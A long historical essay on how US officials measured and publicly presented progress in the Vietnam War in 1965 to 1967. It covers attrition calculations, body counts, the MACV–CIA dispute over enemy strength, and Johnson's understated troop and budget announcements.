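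On 18 March 1967, Westmoreland requested either a "minimum essential" force of about 84,000 extra men or an "optimum" force of about 200,000. His strategy of attrition aimed at a crossover point, where enemy losses would exceed replacements. Enthoven, at Systems Analysis, complained that MACV had offered no analysis showing that the extra troops would prevent a defeat or achieve any specific goal. Enthoven's staff did the calculation themselves, and it appears in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, the Pentagon Papers volume on the troop requests.

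They began with enemy losses from all causes, which peaked at 3,188 a week in the first three months of 1967, up from an average of 2,121 in 1966. MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the communists could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely, so even in its best quarter the command was 77 a week short of the crossover point.

Next they projected how enemy losses would change with more American troops, assuming that those losses would grow in proportion to allied strength. Adding 200,000 Americans raised the projected losses by about 16 percent.

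| Weekly enemy losses | Force already approved | About 84,000 more | About 200,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak rate of early 1967 | 3,188 | 3,404 | 3,696 |
| At the average rate of 1966 | 2,121 | 2,265 | 2,460 |
| Losses the enemy could replace | 3,265 | 3,265 | 3,265 |

With the larger reinforcement and the peak rate, the enemy would lose 3,696 men a week and replace 3,265, a net loss of 431 a week, or about 22,400 a year. Enthoven's staff concluded that eliminating the enemy at that rate would take more than ten years. MACV put enemy strength that May at 292,000, which would take thirteen years to eliminate. With the smaller reinforcement, the net loss would be only 139 a week, and eliminating the same force would take forty years. At the average rate of 1966, enemy losses would stay far below the replacement rate with either reinforcement, so attrition would never end the war.

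Westmoreland had little basis for disputing the replacement figure, because his own messages implied nearly the same one. Van Staaveren reports that in March Westmoreland told the Joint Chiefs that the communists had gained a net 50,000 men since January 1966 despite losing 127,000 in battle. He expected them to lose 140,000 more in 1967 and thought they could still grow by 27,000. That growth would require 167,000 new men in a year, or about 3,200 a week.

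Enthoven told McNamara on 1 May that even the estimate of ten years was too optimistic. It assumed that the enemy's unusually high losses of early 1967 would continue, and that enemy deaths would rise in proportion to the number of allied troops. But during 1966, allied forces had grown by 23 percent and enemy losses by only 13 percent.

He thought he knew why. In a memorandum of 4 May, he described a study of 56 firefights from 1966. Each involved at least a platoon, and his office had reliable, detailed accounts of all of them. The analysts sorted the firefights by how they began.

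| How the fight began | Fights |
|---|---|
| The enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
| The enemy attacked a fixed American position | 17 |
| The enemy ambushed or encircled an American unit on the move | 13 |
| Americans ran into a prepared enemy position that surprised them | 7 |
| Americans attacked an enemy position they already knew about | 3 |
| Americans ambushed an enemy unit | 5 |
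| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in 44 of the 56 fights. The Americans had ambushed the enemy or known fairly well what they were attacking in only eight. An Army study of other battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, had found that the enemy started the fight 88 percent of the time.

If the enemy usually decided whether to fight, they could also roughly control how many men they lost. Enthoven thought they could hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many Americans came. They could replace 3,265 a week, so Hanoi could keep the United States from reaching the crossover point for as long as it wanted. He suspected Hanoi would keep its losses low enough to sustain but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more men, until the American public turned against the war.

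MACV had already admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse battle. General William DePuy had said in a briefing that the better search-and-destroy operations worked, the less often the Viet Cong would "stand and fight". Enthoven was surprised that the command left this out when it calculated how many troops it needed.

The sample was only fifty-six fights, and they may have been written up in detail because they were dramatic. The Army study makes it unlikely that these problems alone explain the result. A stronger objection is that Enthoven treated the enemy's replacement rate as fixed. The generals wanted to lower it with extra troops and wider operations to cut the routes through Laos and Cambodia. If that had worked, the enemy might have reached the crossover point without losing more men. But it required a wider war, which McNamara feared and Johnson would not authorise.

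Enthoven's office went much further in an appendix to his memorandum, calculating that the United States needed 28 *fewer* battalions than McNamara had already approved. The analysts reasoned that 46 mobile battalions had been enough to handle 151 enemy battalions in 1966, so one for every three would be enough, and no reinforcements would be necessary until the enemy had more than 235. They acknowledged that events in the field would have to confirm this. But they were treating the enemy's failure to win battles in 1966 as a measure of what it could do, while arguing in the same set of papers that the enemy chose when to fight. An enemy that controlled the pace of the war might not have been using its full strength. At Tet, nine months later, the communists accepted far higher losses than Enthoven had expected them to accept.

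### Body counts and hamlet scores

*In Retrospect*, McNamara's 1995 memoir with VanDeMark, defends counting enemy bodies as a consequence of the strategy, because nobody could tell whether the crossover point was near without some idea of how many men the enemy was losing. McNamara had learned at Harvard that anyone with a plan must measure whether it is working, and he replies to his critics that "things you can count, you ought to count". He concedes that the reports were often misleading.

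Most of the errors made the body count too high. A commander whose superiors judged him by enemy dead had a reason to overcount, and after a firefight in a village it was often hard to tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer. The Pentagon Papers analysts thought the count was too high but argued that the exaggeration was "reasonably consistent". If so, MACV could still use the count to see whether enemy losses were rising or falling. But attrition depended on losses exceeding replacements, and even a consistent exaggeration made that comparison unreliable because it inflated only the losses. In Enthoven's most favourable case, with 200,000 more American troops and enemy losses at their peak, losses exceeded replacements by 431 a week. That margin disappears if one in eight reported losses never happened.

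Other military statistics looked encouraging at the beginning of 1967. In the second half of 1966 the allies had killed 4.2 enemy soldiers for every man they lost, up from 3.3 in the first half. Enemy attacks by whole battalions had fallen by more than half. Komer, who still worked at the White House, suspected that the war had already reached the crossover point, and Westmoreland concluded in the spring that it had.

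The same figures could be read less optimistically. Small enemy attacks had nearly tripled while large ones were falling, so the enemy might have been changing tactics rather than weakening. The improved kill ratio did not show that South Vietnamese losses had fallen while deaths among the Americans and their other allies had doubled. Not all the generals were optimistic. According to Van Staaveren, the Joint Chiefs saw no "substantial trend" towards the main American objective, and the Air Force's chief of staff expected a long and costly war of attrition. He had wanted to rely more on air power, so he had his own reason to doubt the ground war.

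Pacification was harder to measure than enemy deaths. In early 1967 American officials were offering plans as evidence of progress, such as the programmes Saigon had approved for 1,091 hamlets with about 1.27 million inhabitants. One of the Pentagon Papers analysts remarked that "inputs and plans do not constitute outputs or results". Enthoven pointed out that in the northern provinces, where the Marines had spent a year trying to secure the villages, fewer people lived in areas classed as secure at the end of 1966 than at the beginning.

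The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, was supposed to fix this. Every month the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets on eighteen points, nine about security and nine about development. The grades ran from A, the best, to E, and hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled got a V. A computer turned the grades into national percentages. These ratings were better than the South Vietnamese reports that had misled Washington in 1963, because the advisers answered the same questions each month and had less reason to flatter Saigon.

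But an adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade, little or no Vietnamese and a tour of a year or less. He depended heavily on the South Vietnamese district chief, whose performance he was in effect grading. He rarely slept in the hamlets, although McNamara had told Johnson a few months earlier that in the countryside "the enemy almost completely controls the night". Because the system combined security with development, a new school could help offset the presence of armed men at night in a hamlet's score. The share of people living in secure areas could also rise when refugees fled to the towns, even if the government hadn't gained control of any more hamlets.

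Officials also edited reports before passing them up. McNamara and VanDeMark write that the South Vietnamese sometimes misled the Americans on purpose and were sometimes just too optimistic. In the spring of 1965 the American mission in Saigon drafted a gloomy assessment, and the ambassador cut the worst news from it before cabling it to Washington. The CIA's Saigon station sent its headquarters the full text, so officials who read only the ambassador's cable saw a more hopeful report than the agency's analysts did.

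In September 1967, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the favourable developments in the war. George Allen, one of the agency's most experienced Vietnam analysts, recalled that his office refused. Another part of the agency wrote the list, and Richard Helms, the director, sent it to Rostow with a note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war. By Allen's account, which Ford accepts, Rostow removed the note and gave Johnson the list.

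### The order-of-battle dispute

The fiercest argument was about the order of battle, the official count of enemy forces by type and unit. In *SNIE 14.3 1 67* (1967), the intelligence agencies divided the communist organisation in the South into regular troops, administrative service units, guerrillas, self-defence forces and political cadres. The self-defence forces were part-time village militia, with a secret branch in government-held areas. The agencies gave figures only for the regular troops and said new estimates were being prepared.

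Allen, who had worked on Vietnam for military intelligence before he joined the CIA, said that MACV was still using the "guesstimate" of guerrillas and militia that his team had made in early 1962. Sam Adams, a younger CIA analyst, went to Vietnam, worked through stacks of raw reports, and by December 1966 had concluded that the enemy had about 600,000 people in all. The CIA's estimators put the number lower than Adams did, but agreed that MACV's total was much too low. In May 1967 the agency told the State Department that the true figure was probably around 500,000, while MACV was reporting 292,000.

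Nearly all the gap was in the militia, guerrillas and political cadres. George Carver, Helms's special assistant for Vietnam, thought the figures for regular troops fairly reliable. Some of MACV's own intelligence officers had come to similar conclusions. Moïse, in his guide to the documents, lists a joint MACV and South Vietnamese estimate of 18 May 1967 that greatly raised the figures for guerrillas and both kinds of self-defence forces. General Joseph McChristian, then Westmoreland's intelligence chief, sent it to Komer, who had just moved to Saigon as Westmoreland's deputy for pacification.

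The command did not adopt the new numbers. Colonel Gains Hawkins ran MACV's order-of-battle section and later wrote the article "Being Ordered to Lie". According to Allen, Hawkins told him in July that he too believed the total was about 500,000. But Hawkins also told him that "our hands are tied; this is a command position", and that the total had to stay below 300,000.

Helms wanted all the agencies to agree on a number for a formal estimate, and in June he called this "the most important disagreement about the war". Over the next few months senior officials explained in cables why they objected to a higher figure:

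- On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned that including the self-defence forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The press had a figure of 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".
- Komer had already told Carver that a higher total would cause a "ruckus" and widen the credibility gap, the phrase then current for public distrust of official statements about the war.
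- Rostow advised Johnson that the press might "latch on to previous underestimate" and start talking about the credibility gap again.
- In October Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador, warned the White House that the effect would be "devastating" if word leaked out that the enemy seemed stronger than ever.

Abrams had a point, because many readers would have taken a higher total to mean that the enemy had grown, when the increase would have come mostly from better counting. MACV could have explained this. Abrams instead recommended leaving the self-defence forces out altogether, in a message that gave a figure for them. Rostow's word "underestimate" is also hard to reconcile with a belief that the old figure was right.

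In September Carver took a team of analysts, including Adams, to Saigon to settle the matter. On the 10th he cabled Helms that the mission was "frustratingly unproductive since MACV stonewalling, obviously under orders". The next day General Phillip Davidson, McChristian's successor, told Carver that MACV's figures were its final offer. Komer spoke for an hour about the need to protect the image of progress, and said giving any number for the irregulars would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Allen later described a dinner at which Komer told Carver that the true order-of-battle figure, whatever it was, was "beside the point".

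Two days later Carver gave way. The agreement of 14 September put enemy strength at 249,000 troops and guerrillas, listed the 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the self-defence forces. Adams was furious. Some colleagues later said that Helms had ordered Carver to settle, but Carver denied it, and Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember sending such a cable. He did say that Carver knew he wanted agreement and that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". At the time, Helms was also defending the CIA's bleak assessment of the bombing against the military and the White House, and he may not have wanted a second fight.

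The joint estimate, issued on 13 November, put regular troops at 118,000 and guerrillas at 70,000 to 90,000. Ford adds these up to at most 208,000 and calls that a substantial cut from the September figure, but he leaves out 35,000 to 40,000 administrative service troops. Including them raises the top of the range to 248,000, almost exactly what Carver had agreed to. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000, but the new one explained that the categories had changed, so the two totals could not properly be compared. It also stated that the enemy's whole military and political organisation was "of course considerably greater". Both warnings came well after the headline figures, where a busy official could easily miss them.

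MACV explained even less to the public. Before the estimate came out, a CIA officer read MACV's draft press statement and called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village". MACV still announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. The enemy's regular and guerrilla forces may well have been shrinking. But the announcement was misleading, because MACV did not tell reporters that Westmoreland's own deputy had put the total, including the self-defence forces, above 420,000 three months earlier.

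The dispute also affected calculations of attrition. When troops killed a member of the self-defence forces in a firefight, the death could go into the body count even though the order of battle no longer included those forces. MACV could thus subtract deaths from a total that did not include the people killed. The size of the total also mattered. At a net loss of 431 people a week, eliminating an enemy force of 500,000 would take twenty-two years, compared with thirteen years for a force of 292,000.

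### The leak, the documentary and the trial

The dispute became public on 19 March 1968, seven weeks after the Tet offensive began, when Neil Sheehan wrote about it in the *New York Times*, with Ellsberg as his source. Adams published his own account in *Harper's* in 1975, and a House committee held hearings on the dispute late that year. In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a television documentary based on Adams's research. It accused the command of deliberately understating the enemy's strength, and also charged that MACV had underestimated the number of North Vietnamese soldiers entering the South in the months before Tet.

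Westmoreland sued CBS, Adams and several CBS employees for libel, and the trial began in late 1984. As a public figure, he had to prove both that the documentary was false and that its makers knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. He withdrew the suit in February 1985, shortly before the jury was due to deliberate, so the jury never decided whether the documentary was accurate. CBS paid him nothing and said it did not believe he had been unpatriotic or disloyal in doing his duty as he saw it.

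The evidence from the case is much more useful than its outcome. The case made many documents public, including the cables from Abrams and Carver. McChristian and Hawkins both testified that political considerations had held the total down and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Daniel Graham, the colonel who had defended MACV's figure in Saigon, privately admitted to Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed it. Moïse thinks the programme did "pretty well" at proving that officers had distorted the estimates under pressure from their superiors. He criticises its makers for giving little time to witnesses who disagreed, but finds that those who got the most screen time described events accurately.

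He also thinks CBS was wrong about who was deceived. The programme let viewers believe that Johnson did not know about the higher figures, but he seems to have known a good deal about them. Rostow had written to him about the underestimate, and the day after the November estimate came out, Helms told Johnson he had considered not publishing it because the numbers were so sensitive. McNamara and VanDeMark reject the charge that Westmoreland lied to the President and the secretary of defense. McNamara was in a poor position to claim he had been fooled, since he had asked the CIA in April 1967 for its own regular assessments of enemy strength. Reporters did not have the higher figures, and neither did most of the officials and legislators who relied on the published totals.

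### The case for MACV

Although MACV's analysts were under pressure, the CIA's figures were not necessarily all right. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of intelligence analysis, approved the November estimate and later defended it because the agency's higher number rested on "spongy" evidence and a complicated method. Even the CIA's estimators thought Adams's figure of 600,000 was too high. MACV also had a reason to separate militia from soldiers. An old man who guarded a village part-time was not equivalent to a North Vietnamese infantryman, and a total that combined them was easy to misread. But the militia did matter in the fighting. Carver himself told the Pentagon that the Viet Cong "not infrequently" gave irregulars combat tasks. Listing the militia separately, with a number and a warning about its uncertainty, would have met the command's objection without hiding them.

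MACV was also right that the war was hurting the enemy. In *Reactions to Various US Courses of Action* (1967), a memorandum of 23 May, CIA analysts wrote that the communists were suffering heavy losses, finding it harder to recruit in the South and showing signs of declining morale. They thought Hanoi would regard another 200,000 American troops as a greater threat than more bombing. They also thought the Viet Cong might lose their political base if the Americans could keep the North Vietnamese regulars in the uplands, away from most of the population. *The Vietnam Situation* (1967), another CIA study of the same date, described American operations as "increasingly effective".

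The paper nevertheless found that the enemy's main forces had continued to grow, and it predicted that the communists would maintain their overall strength for the coming year. Westmoreland believed that the crossover point had arrived, but the CIA never saw enemy numbers fall. McNamara and VanDeMark write that the CIA was right.

Carver thought Tet had vindicated the September agreement. He argued that because the communists could not follow up their first attacks, they could not have had the hundreds of thousands of extra men that Adams described. The political scientist James Wirtz went further, suggesting that MACV's figures for combat forces might have been too high, which Moïse calls "preposterous". Carver's argument is also weak. Most of the people in dispute were village militia and political workers, and nobody had claimed that they could storm a city. The heavy fighting also went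 on for months, which most readers of MACV's announcement would not have expected.

The CIA's analysts were sometimes optimistic too. In March 1967 Carver told Rostow that the chances were considerably better than even that within about eighteen months only "the willfully obtuse" would not see that the insurgency was failing. On 8 December the agency's Saigon station reported that captured documents called for coordinated attacks throughout South Vietnam, and that the war was probably nearing a turning point. Carver passed the report to Rostow a week later, warning that it "should not be read as the considered view of this Agency", and the attacks began at the end of January.

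## Why the White House wanted good news in public

The commanders who resisted a higher count of enemy forces in 1967 were protecting an image of success that Lyndon Johnson also wanted. He was trying to get a huge programme of domestic laws through Congress, keep American promises believable abroad, convince Hanoi that it could not outlast him, and win elections. In 1965 he understated the size of the war he was entering. By 1967 its size was obvious, and he and his staff were trying to show that the war was going well.

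### April 1965: a new mission without an announcement

On 1 April 1965 Johnson decided that the Marines guarding the air base at Da Nang could go out and fight. McGeorge Bundy recorded the decision on 6 April in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965), which also approved two more Marine battalions and 18,000 to 20,000 extra support troops. Bundy passed on Johnson's instructions to move the troops quickly but "minimize any appearance of sudden changes in policy", and to make no statement about the moves without McNamara's direct approval. Johnson wanted the changes to be understood as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy".

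Some of these instructions may have been ordinary military secrecy, since armies often hide deployments until the troops are in place. But the last one concerned what people should think once they knew about the deployment. The order mainly kept the Marines' new mission from Americans, because the Viet Cong would find out when the Marines attacked them and the South Vietnamese government was going to be told anyway. Maxwell Taylor cabled from Saigon on 4 April that, unless he heard otherwise, he would tell South Vietnam's leaders that the Marines could now operate up to 50 miles from their bases, according to the chronology in the Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*.

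In February 1966 McNamara remarked to McNaughton that there was "not a piece of paper – no record" showing when the United States had gone from advising to fighting, according to McNaughton's diary, quoted by Basha i Novosejt. Bundy's memorandum comes close to being such a record. Johnson had made the change look so gradual that even his secretary of defense apparently could not say when it happened.

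### July 1965: what Johnson approved and what he announced

On 7 June Westmoreland asked for a large, open-ended build-up and permission to go after the enemy throughout South Vietnam. The South Vietnamese army was losing badly, and the government in Saigon fell five days later. The request grew into a plan for 44 battalions, 34 of them American. McNamara supported the plan, but Bundy told him it was "rash to the point of folly", according to *No Good Choices* (Bator, 2007). Francis Bator was Johnson's deputy national security adviser, though he worked on Europe rather than Vietnam.

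Early in July McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, described three possible courses:

- The United States could cut its losses and withdraw on the best terms available.
- It could stay at about 75,000 troops and hope for a lucky break, although its position would probably weaken.
- It could greatly increase the military pressure and also try to start negotiations.

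He argued for the increase, but he wrote that the war "is one of attrition and will be a long one". He warned that the troops could not in practice come home once they had gone, that American casualties would rise, and that the war might test the endurance of Americans at home as much as that of the two sides in Vietnam.

On 2 July Johnson reminded McNamara on the telephone that they had not meant to send nearly so many ground troops when they asked Congress for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution. Now they were sending them, he said, "and we know it's going to be bad".

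McNamara flew to Saigon in the middle of the month. On the 17th his deputy, Cyrus Vance, cabled him that the President had decided to send all 34 American battalions. According to Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*, McNamara returned and recommended a force of about 175,000 by the end of the year, with perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966. He thought about 500 Americans a month might be dying by the end of 1965. Even a victory over the enemy's large units could "merely drive the VC back into the trees", where American troops would be of limited use.

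The advisers who met in the Cabinet Room on 21 July disagreed about the war but mostly agreed that the public needed a serious explanation. McNamara said it should come within a week. George Ball, the under secretary of state, who wanted to withdraw, said that they could not let the country wake up one morning to heavy casualties and that they "need to be damn serious with the American public". Bundy rejected Ball's advice to withdraw, but he wanted to make clear that no single action would bring a quick victory.

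The next day Ellsberg, who then worked for McNaughton, drafted a speech for McNamara that was fairly frank about the size of the force and what the troops would do. Johnson's announcement six days later was much less frank.

| | McNamara's advice, 20–21 July | Ellsberg's draft, 22 July | Johnson's announcement, 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 175,000 in South Vietnam by the end of 1965 | About 100,000 to join those already there | From 75,000 to 125,000 "almost immediately", with more later |
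| Role | Take the offensive | Guard bases and, when needed, "as they surely will be", go on active combat missions | No change in policy |
| Reserves | Call up 235,000 | Call up some units | No call-up for now |

The Pentagon Papers analysts also found a draft press release by McNamara, possibly the same text, that included the figure of 100,000. They added that the information "was not given out".

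By then Johnson had decided against calling up the reserves, so McNamara could not have given Ellsberg's speech as written. Johnson could still have kept the number and the sentence about combat, but he gave the smaller figure at a midday press conference, where he also announced his nomination of Abe Fortas to the Supreme Court. He said that commanders would need more troops and would get them, and that the monthly draft would rise from 17,000 men to 35,000. He did not say that he had already approved many of those extra troops. Two days later the Joint Chiefs listed the approved force as 193,887.

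A reporter asked whether the United States was giving up its policy of leaving most of the attacking to the South Vietnamese while Americans guarded bases and helped in emergencies. "It does not imply any change in policy whatever," Johnson replied. Westmoreland had been free to send American troops into combat anywhere in South Vietnam since June, and on June 27 he had sent a force deep into a Viet Cong base area. Johnson let stand the reporter's assumption that the old policy was still in force, though one could defend his answer by saying that the policy had already changed, so the new troops did not change it.

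Some journalists were suspicious, and the Harvard Crimson's *Highlights of Johnson Speech* mentioned recent newspaper reports that even the starting figure of 75,000 was too low. At the end of August, the White House's *Public Affairs Policy Committee for Vietnam* (1965) asked all government agencies to keep the Vietnamese military role in mind in their press releases, because the President had stressed it on August 23. The Marines had just fought their first large battle of the war, near Chu Lai.

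### Domestic laws, elections and the cost of the war

Johnson's domestic programme, the Great Society, was at a delicate stage that July. On 30 June, Congress had nearly defeated his bill to help poor families pay their rent. The two houses were due to settle the final text of the voting rights bill and of Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly, at the end of the month. Bator argues that this timetable largely explains what Johnson did in Vietnam. Johnson believed that if he abandoned South Vietnam, Congress would kill the Great Society. But if he had asked for reserves, higher taxes and a new war resolution, Vietnam would have become the main business of Congress in the same weeks.

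Bator's best evidence is what Johnson removed from the plan. Over six weeks, Johnson kept nearly all of Westmoreland's troops but dropped every step that would have forced him to admit that the United States was taking over the war. He declared no national emergency, asked for no tax increase and gave no evening television speech. When Bundy pressed him to accept a full Senate debate, Johnson told an aide that he had to "really embarrass" Bundy to make him stop. Bator was fond of Johnson and admits that nobody can know what he was thinking, but the notes of Johnson's meeting on 21 July support Bator's account. After hours discussing the war, the President asked how his health and economic projects could "compete with McNamara in the press".

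Johnson gave another reason in his memoir, excerpted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*. He feared that if he went onto a war footing, North Vietnam would ask China and the Soviet Union for more help and they would have to give it. He decided to supply the commanders without making "threatening noises", and believed Americans would support him without anything "too provocative and warlike".

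Both explanations fit his refusal to call up the reserves, but only the domestic one can explain how he handled the cost of the war, because an American tax increase would not have led China to intervene.

In May 1965 Johnson asked Congress for $700 million for Vietnam, warning that he could not guarantee it would be the last request, and in August he asked for another $1.7 billion. The rest of the cost was left for the January 1966 budget, which McNamara prepared on the assumption that the war would end by June 1967. A few weeks earlier, McNamara had sent his officials deployment tables that put American strength at 393,000 in June 1967, according to the chronology in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*. The Pentagon was therefore planning deployments for a longer war than it had budgeted for.

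The cost of the war soon doubled from earlier projections. Basha i Novosejt writes that William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had raised interest rates in December 1965 once he understood how far McNamara had manipulated the figures. The stock market fell as other people worked this out. Johnson's chief economic adviser and his budget director urged him to raise taxes. A temporary excise tax took effect in March, but Johnson refused to seek a broad increase. He complained that people discussing the problem in an election year "must not admit it, not even feel it" in their own minds. He said that if he could keep the budget low, "I could get my Great Society authorized".

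Consumer prices rose by 1.6 percent in 1965, 2.9 percent in 1966 and more than 4 percent in 1968. The war was not the only cause, because Congress had cut taxes in 1964 and unemployment was already low. But a tax increase in early 1966 would have reduced the pressure on prices, and Congress did not pass a general one until June 1968. Senators who had voted for the war's budgets accused McNamara of not being candid. Johnson's effort to manage Congress had also left his own economists short of information, and McNamara had warned him that the Pentagon needed to be more open with them if he wanted good advice.

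Johnson's electoral motive is hard to separate from his legislative one, because he needed Democratic seats to pass his laws. During the 1964 campaign he told a crowd in Ohio that he would not send American boys to do "what Asian boys ought to be doing for themselves". Having won a landslide after saying that, he had an obvious reason to insist nine months later that his policy had not changed. The evidence for 1966 is more direct, because Johnson himself objected to talk of a tax increase in an election year. Despite his silence, the Democrats lost 47 House seats that November.

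He also had to worry about voters and politicians who wanted a bigger war. Bator quotes Bundy's joke that the dominoes Johnson feared would roll from former president Eisenhower's farm at Gettysburg, knocking over senators on the way. Eisenhower had become a firm believer in winning. If Johnson had told the public that 175,000 men might produce only a long and uncertain war, his middle course would have been harder to defend. Supporters of withdrawal would have asked why he was sending the troops, and Eisenhower's side would have asked why he was not invading the North.

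### Reputation and bargaining

On 24 March 1965 McNaughton wrote the first draft of a plan for McNamara. In this draft, McNaughton's *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), he gave each American aim in South Vietnam a weight:

- 70 percent was to avoid "a humiliating US defeat", for the sake of the country's reputation as a guarantor of its allies.
- 20 percent was to keep South Vietnam and the territory next to it out of Chinese hands.
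- 10 percent was to let the South Vietnamese "enjoy a better, freer way of life".

He added that the aim was not to "help a friend", although it would be hard to stay if Saigon asked the Americans to leave. The percentages were one official's ranking of priorities in an unfinished draft, and he had not calculated them. But other advisers also put reputation first. In the July meetings Rusk said that if communist governments saw the United States abandon a commitment, he did not know where they would stop. Johnson asked whether other countries would call "Uncle Sam" a paper tiger.

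Johnson gave the public part of this reasoning on 28 July, when he said that three presidents had given their word and that the country could not dishonour it. But he also said that they had promised to help defend a "small and valiant nation", and he spoke of the terror that would follow if Americans left. He was asking families to send their sons to help the South Vietnamese, whose freedom McNaughton had counted as a tenth of the reason for being there.

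McNaughton's draft also shows why good news mattered to officials who thought this way. If the United States was fighting mainly to look strong and reliable, publicly admitting that it was failing would do some of the damage it was fighting to prevent. He wanted the country to come out of Vietnam looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied", even if the patient died. He named four audiences: the Communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public. The government could not tell one of them that the war was going badly without the others hearing.

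He also suggested that if the United States lost, officials should publicise the "congenital impossibility" of the South Vietnamese case. The reasons he listed included long borders that let the enemy through, quarrelling factions, the mess left by the French and a late American start. All of these were already true in March 1965, but he proposed explaining them to the public only after a defeat.

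Officials also thought that public confidence could help them bargain. In July McNamara sent Johnson a CIA estimate that Hanoi would probably change its strategy only if North Vietnam was suffering increasingly damaging attacks and its leaders saw no early victory and no hope "that they can simply outlast the US". If the estimate was right, every report of doubt in Washington gave Hanoi a reason to wait. McNaughton applied the same reasoning to the bombing. He wanted a "circuit-breaker", a way to level off the bombing if it threatened to bring China into the war, but he wanted this possibility kept secret so that the campaign would "appear to be relentless".

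He also worried about South Vietnamese morale. He thought one way the Saigon government might collapse was for its leaders, in "a temporary funk", to start dealing secretly with the Viet Cong. An American president who said openly that their army was near defeat might have helped cause that.

### The campaign of 1967 and the Tet offensive

Johnson had at first needed to persuade people that the war was small, but by the summer of 1967 he had to persuade them that it was not a stalemate. In August 1965 Gallup found that 24 percent of Americans thought sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. By October 1967 the figure was 47 percent, slightly more than the share who disagreed.

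The White House responded with an organised campaign. *Vietnam, the Media, and Public Support for the War* (Lester, 1986), a guide to the files in Johnson's presidential library, lists hundreds of pages on public relations from that September to November, including folders on the "stalemate" issue, "war progress" and the disputed count of the enemy. An internal Vietnam Information Group worked on the government's case, and a National Citizens' Committee for Peace with Freedom in Vietnam supported the policy from outside. Fred Panzer, on the White House staff, specialised in polls. In 1965 Johnson had tried to keep the war from crowding his other business out of the news, but now his staff were putting out news about it.

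In November Johnson brought Westmoreland and Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador, home to report progress. On the 21st, Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy had been winning in 1965 but was now certainly losing, and that "the end begins to come into view". He also said that week that the United States might be able to start reducing its forces within two years.

Westmoreland had believed since the spring that the enemy was losing men faster than it could replace them, so he was probably telling the press what he thought. But Johnson had received McNamara's pessimistic memorandum of 1 November three weeks earlier. The White House had Westmoreland speak to reporters and kept McNamara's advice secret, so it could mislead the public even when the official speaking was sincere.

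The campaign seems to have worked for a short time. In July 1967 about a third of the people Gallup asked thought the United States and its allies were making progress in the war. By the end of the year half did. The Tet offensive began ten weeks after Westmoreland's speech. In February the share who saw progress fell back to about a third, and by June it was below one in five. Approval of Johnson's handling of the war dropped from about 40 percent in January to 26 percent in late March.

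After Tet, Americans lost confidence in the reports of progress, and in the President who had issued them, much faster than they turned against the war itself. The share who called themselves hawks, meaning they wanted more military effort, rose at first and passed 60 percent in early February. The share who thought sending troops had been a mistake rose only from 45 percent in December to 49 percent in March.

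The credibility gap was older than Tet. Reporters had been using the phrase since 1965, the year of the announcement that policy had not changed. An offensive that reached the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon would also have shocked people even if officials had briefed them honestly. Some officials had given a warning, too. In December General Wheeler said in a speech in Detroit that the communists might attempt a desperate thrust like Germany's in the Battle of the Bulge. But that was one remark amid months of organised good news, and few Americans could have expected anything like Tet.

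### The defence of reticence

Officials at war have serious reasons to keep their doubts private. The enemy can read about those doubts in the newspapers and plan around them. In a war of endurance, a government that publicly discusses giving up may persuade the other side to hold on, which may prolong the fighting and lead to more deaths. An allied army close to collapse may collapse if it hears that its protector expects it to. Officials also don't know how the war will end. In 1965 Johnson's advisers were gambling on poor odds, but they didn't know that they would lose. Escalating quietly can also be safer than escalating openly, because rival powers find it easier to stay out when nobody has publicly challenged them.

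Bator accepts some of this. He writes that candour in 1965 "would have demoralized Saigon" and weakened the American position with Hanoi, but that it would have been well worth the harm. The cases from these years suggest that the harm would often have been smaller than he assumes, because much of what Johnson hid was of little use to the enemy.

The troop numbers are the clearest example. If officials wanted to convince Hanoi that they would not quit, 175,000 was a better number to announce than 125,000, and Hanoi would soon meet the new battalions in the field anyway. The bargaining argument was therefore a reason to be more open about the build-up. Only the fear of provoking China and the Soviet Union supported the smaller figure. Johnson had reason to be careful, since China had entered the Korean War in 1950 after American officials had decided that it would not. But the intelligence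 agencies consistently discounted Chinese intervention in Vietnam, and McNamara thought the risk would stay small if the United States did not invade the North. On 21 July he worried that Hanoi might mistake the build-up for preparations to invade, and he wanted the administration's public actions to show otherwise. Saying what the troops were for might have reduced the danger.

The defence is stronger for McNaughton's secret plan to level off the bombing, since publishing it would have shown Hanoi exactly how much it had to endure. It also supports keeping private some of the criticism of the Saigon government, which was so fragile that a president's words could affect it. But it does not support hiding the war budget, because Hanoi had little to gain from learning that the Pentagon needed billions more dollars, while members of Congress and the President's own economists needed to know.

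Secrecy also made the war harder to manage. Bator argues that a president who is hiding that he is leading the country into war cannot openly argue with his field commander about how to fight it. Johnson controlled the bombing closely but left the ground strategy in South Vietnam to Westmoreland. He also went to war without a fresh vote in the Senate, although he often said Truman's great mistake in Korea was not asking Congress for a declaration of war. Bator thinks Johnson could have pulled out much more easily in 1967 or 1968 if he had explained the limited stakes and the poor odds in 1965. That is possible, but a Congress that had voted for the war might also have insisted on winning it.

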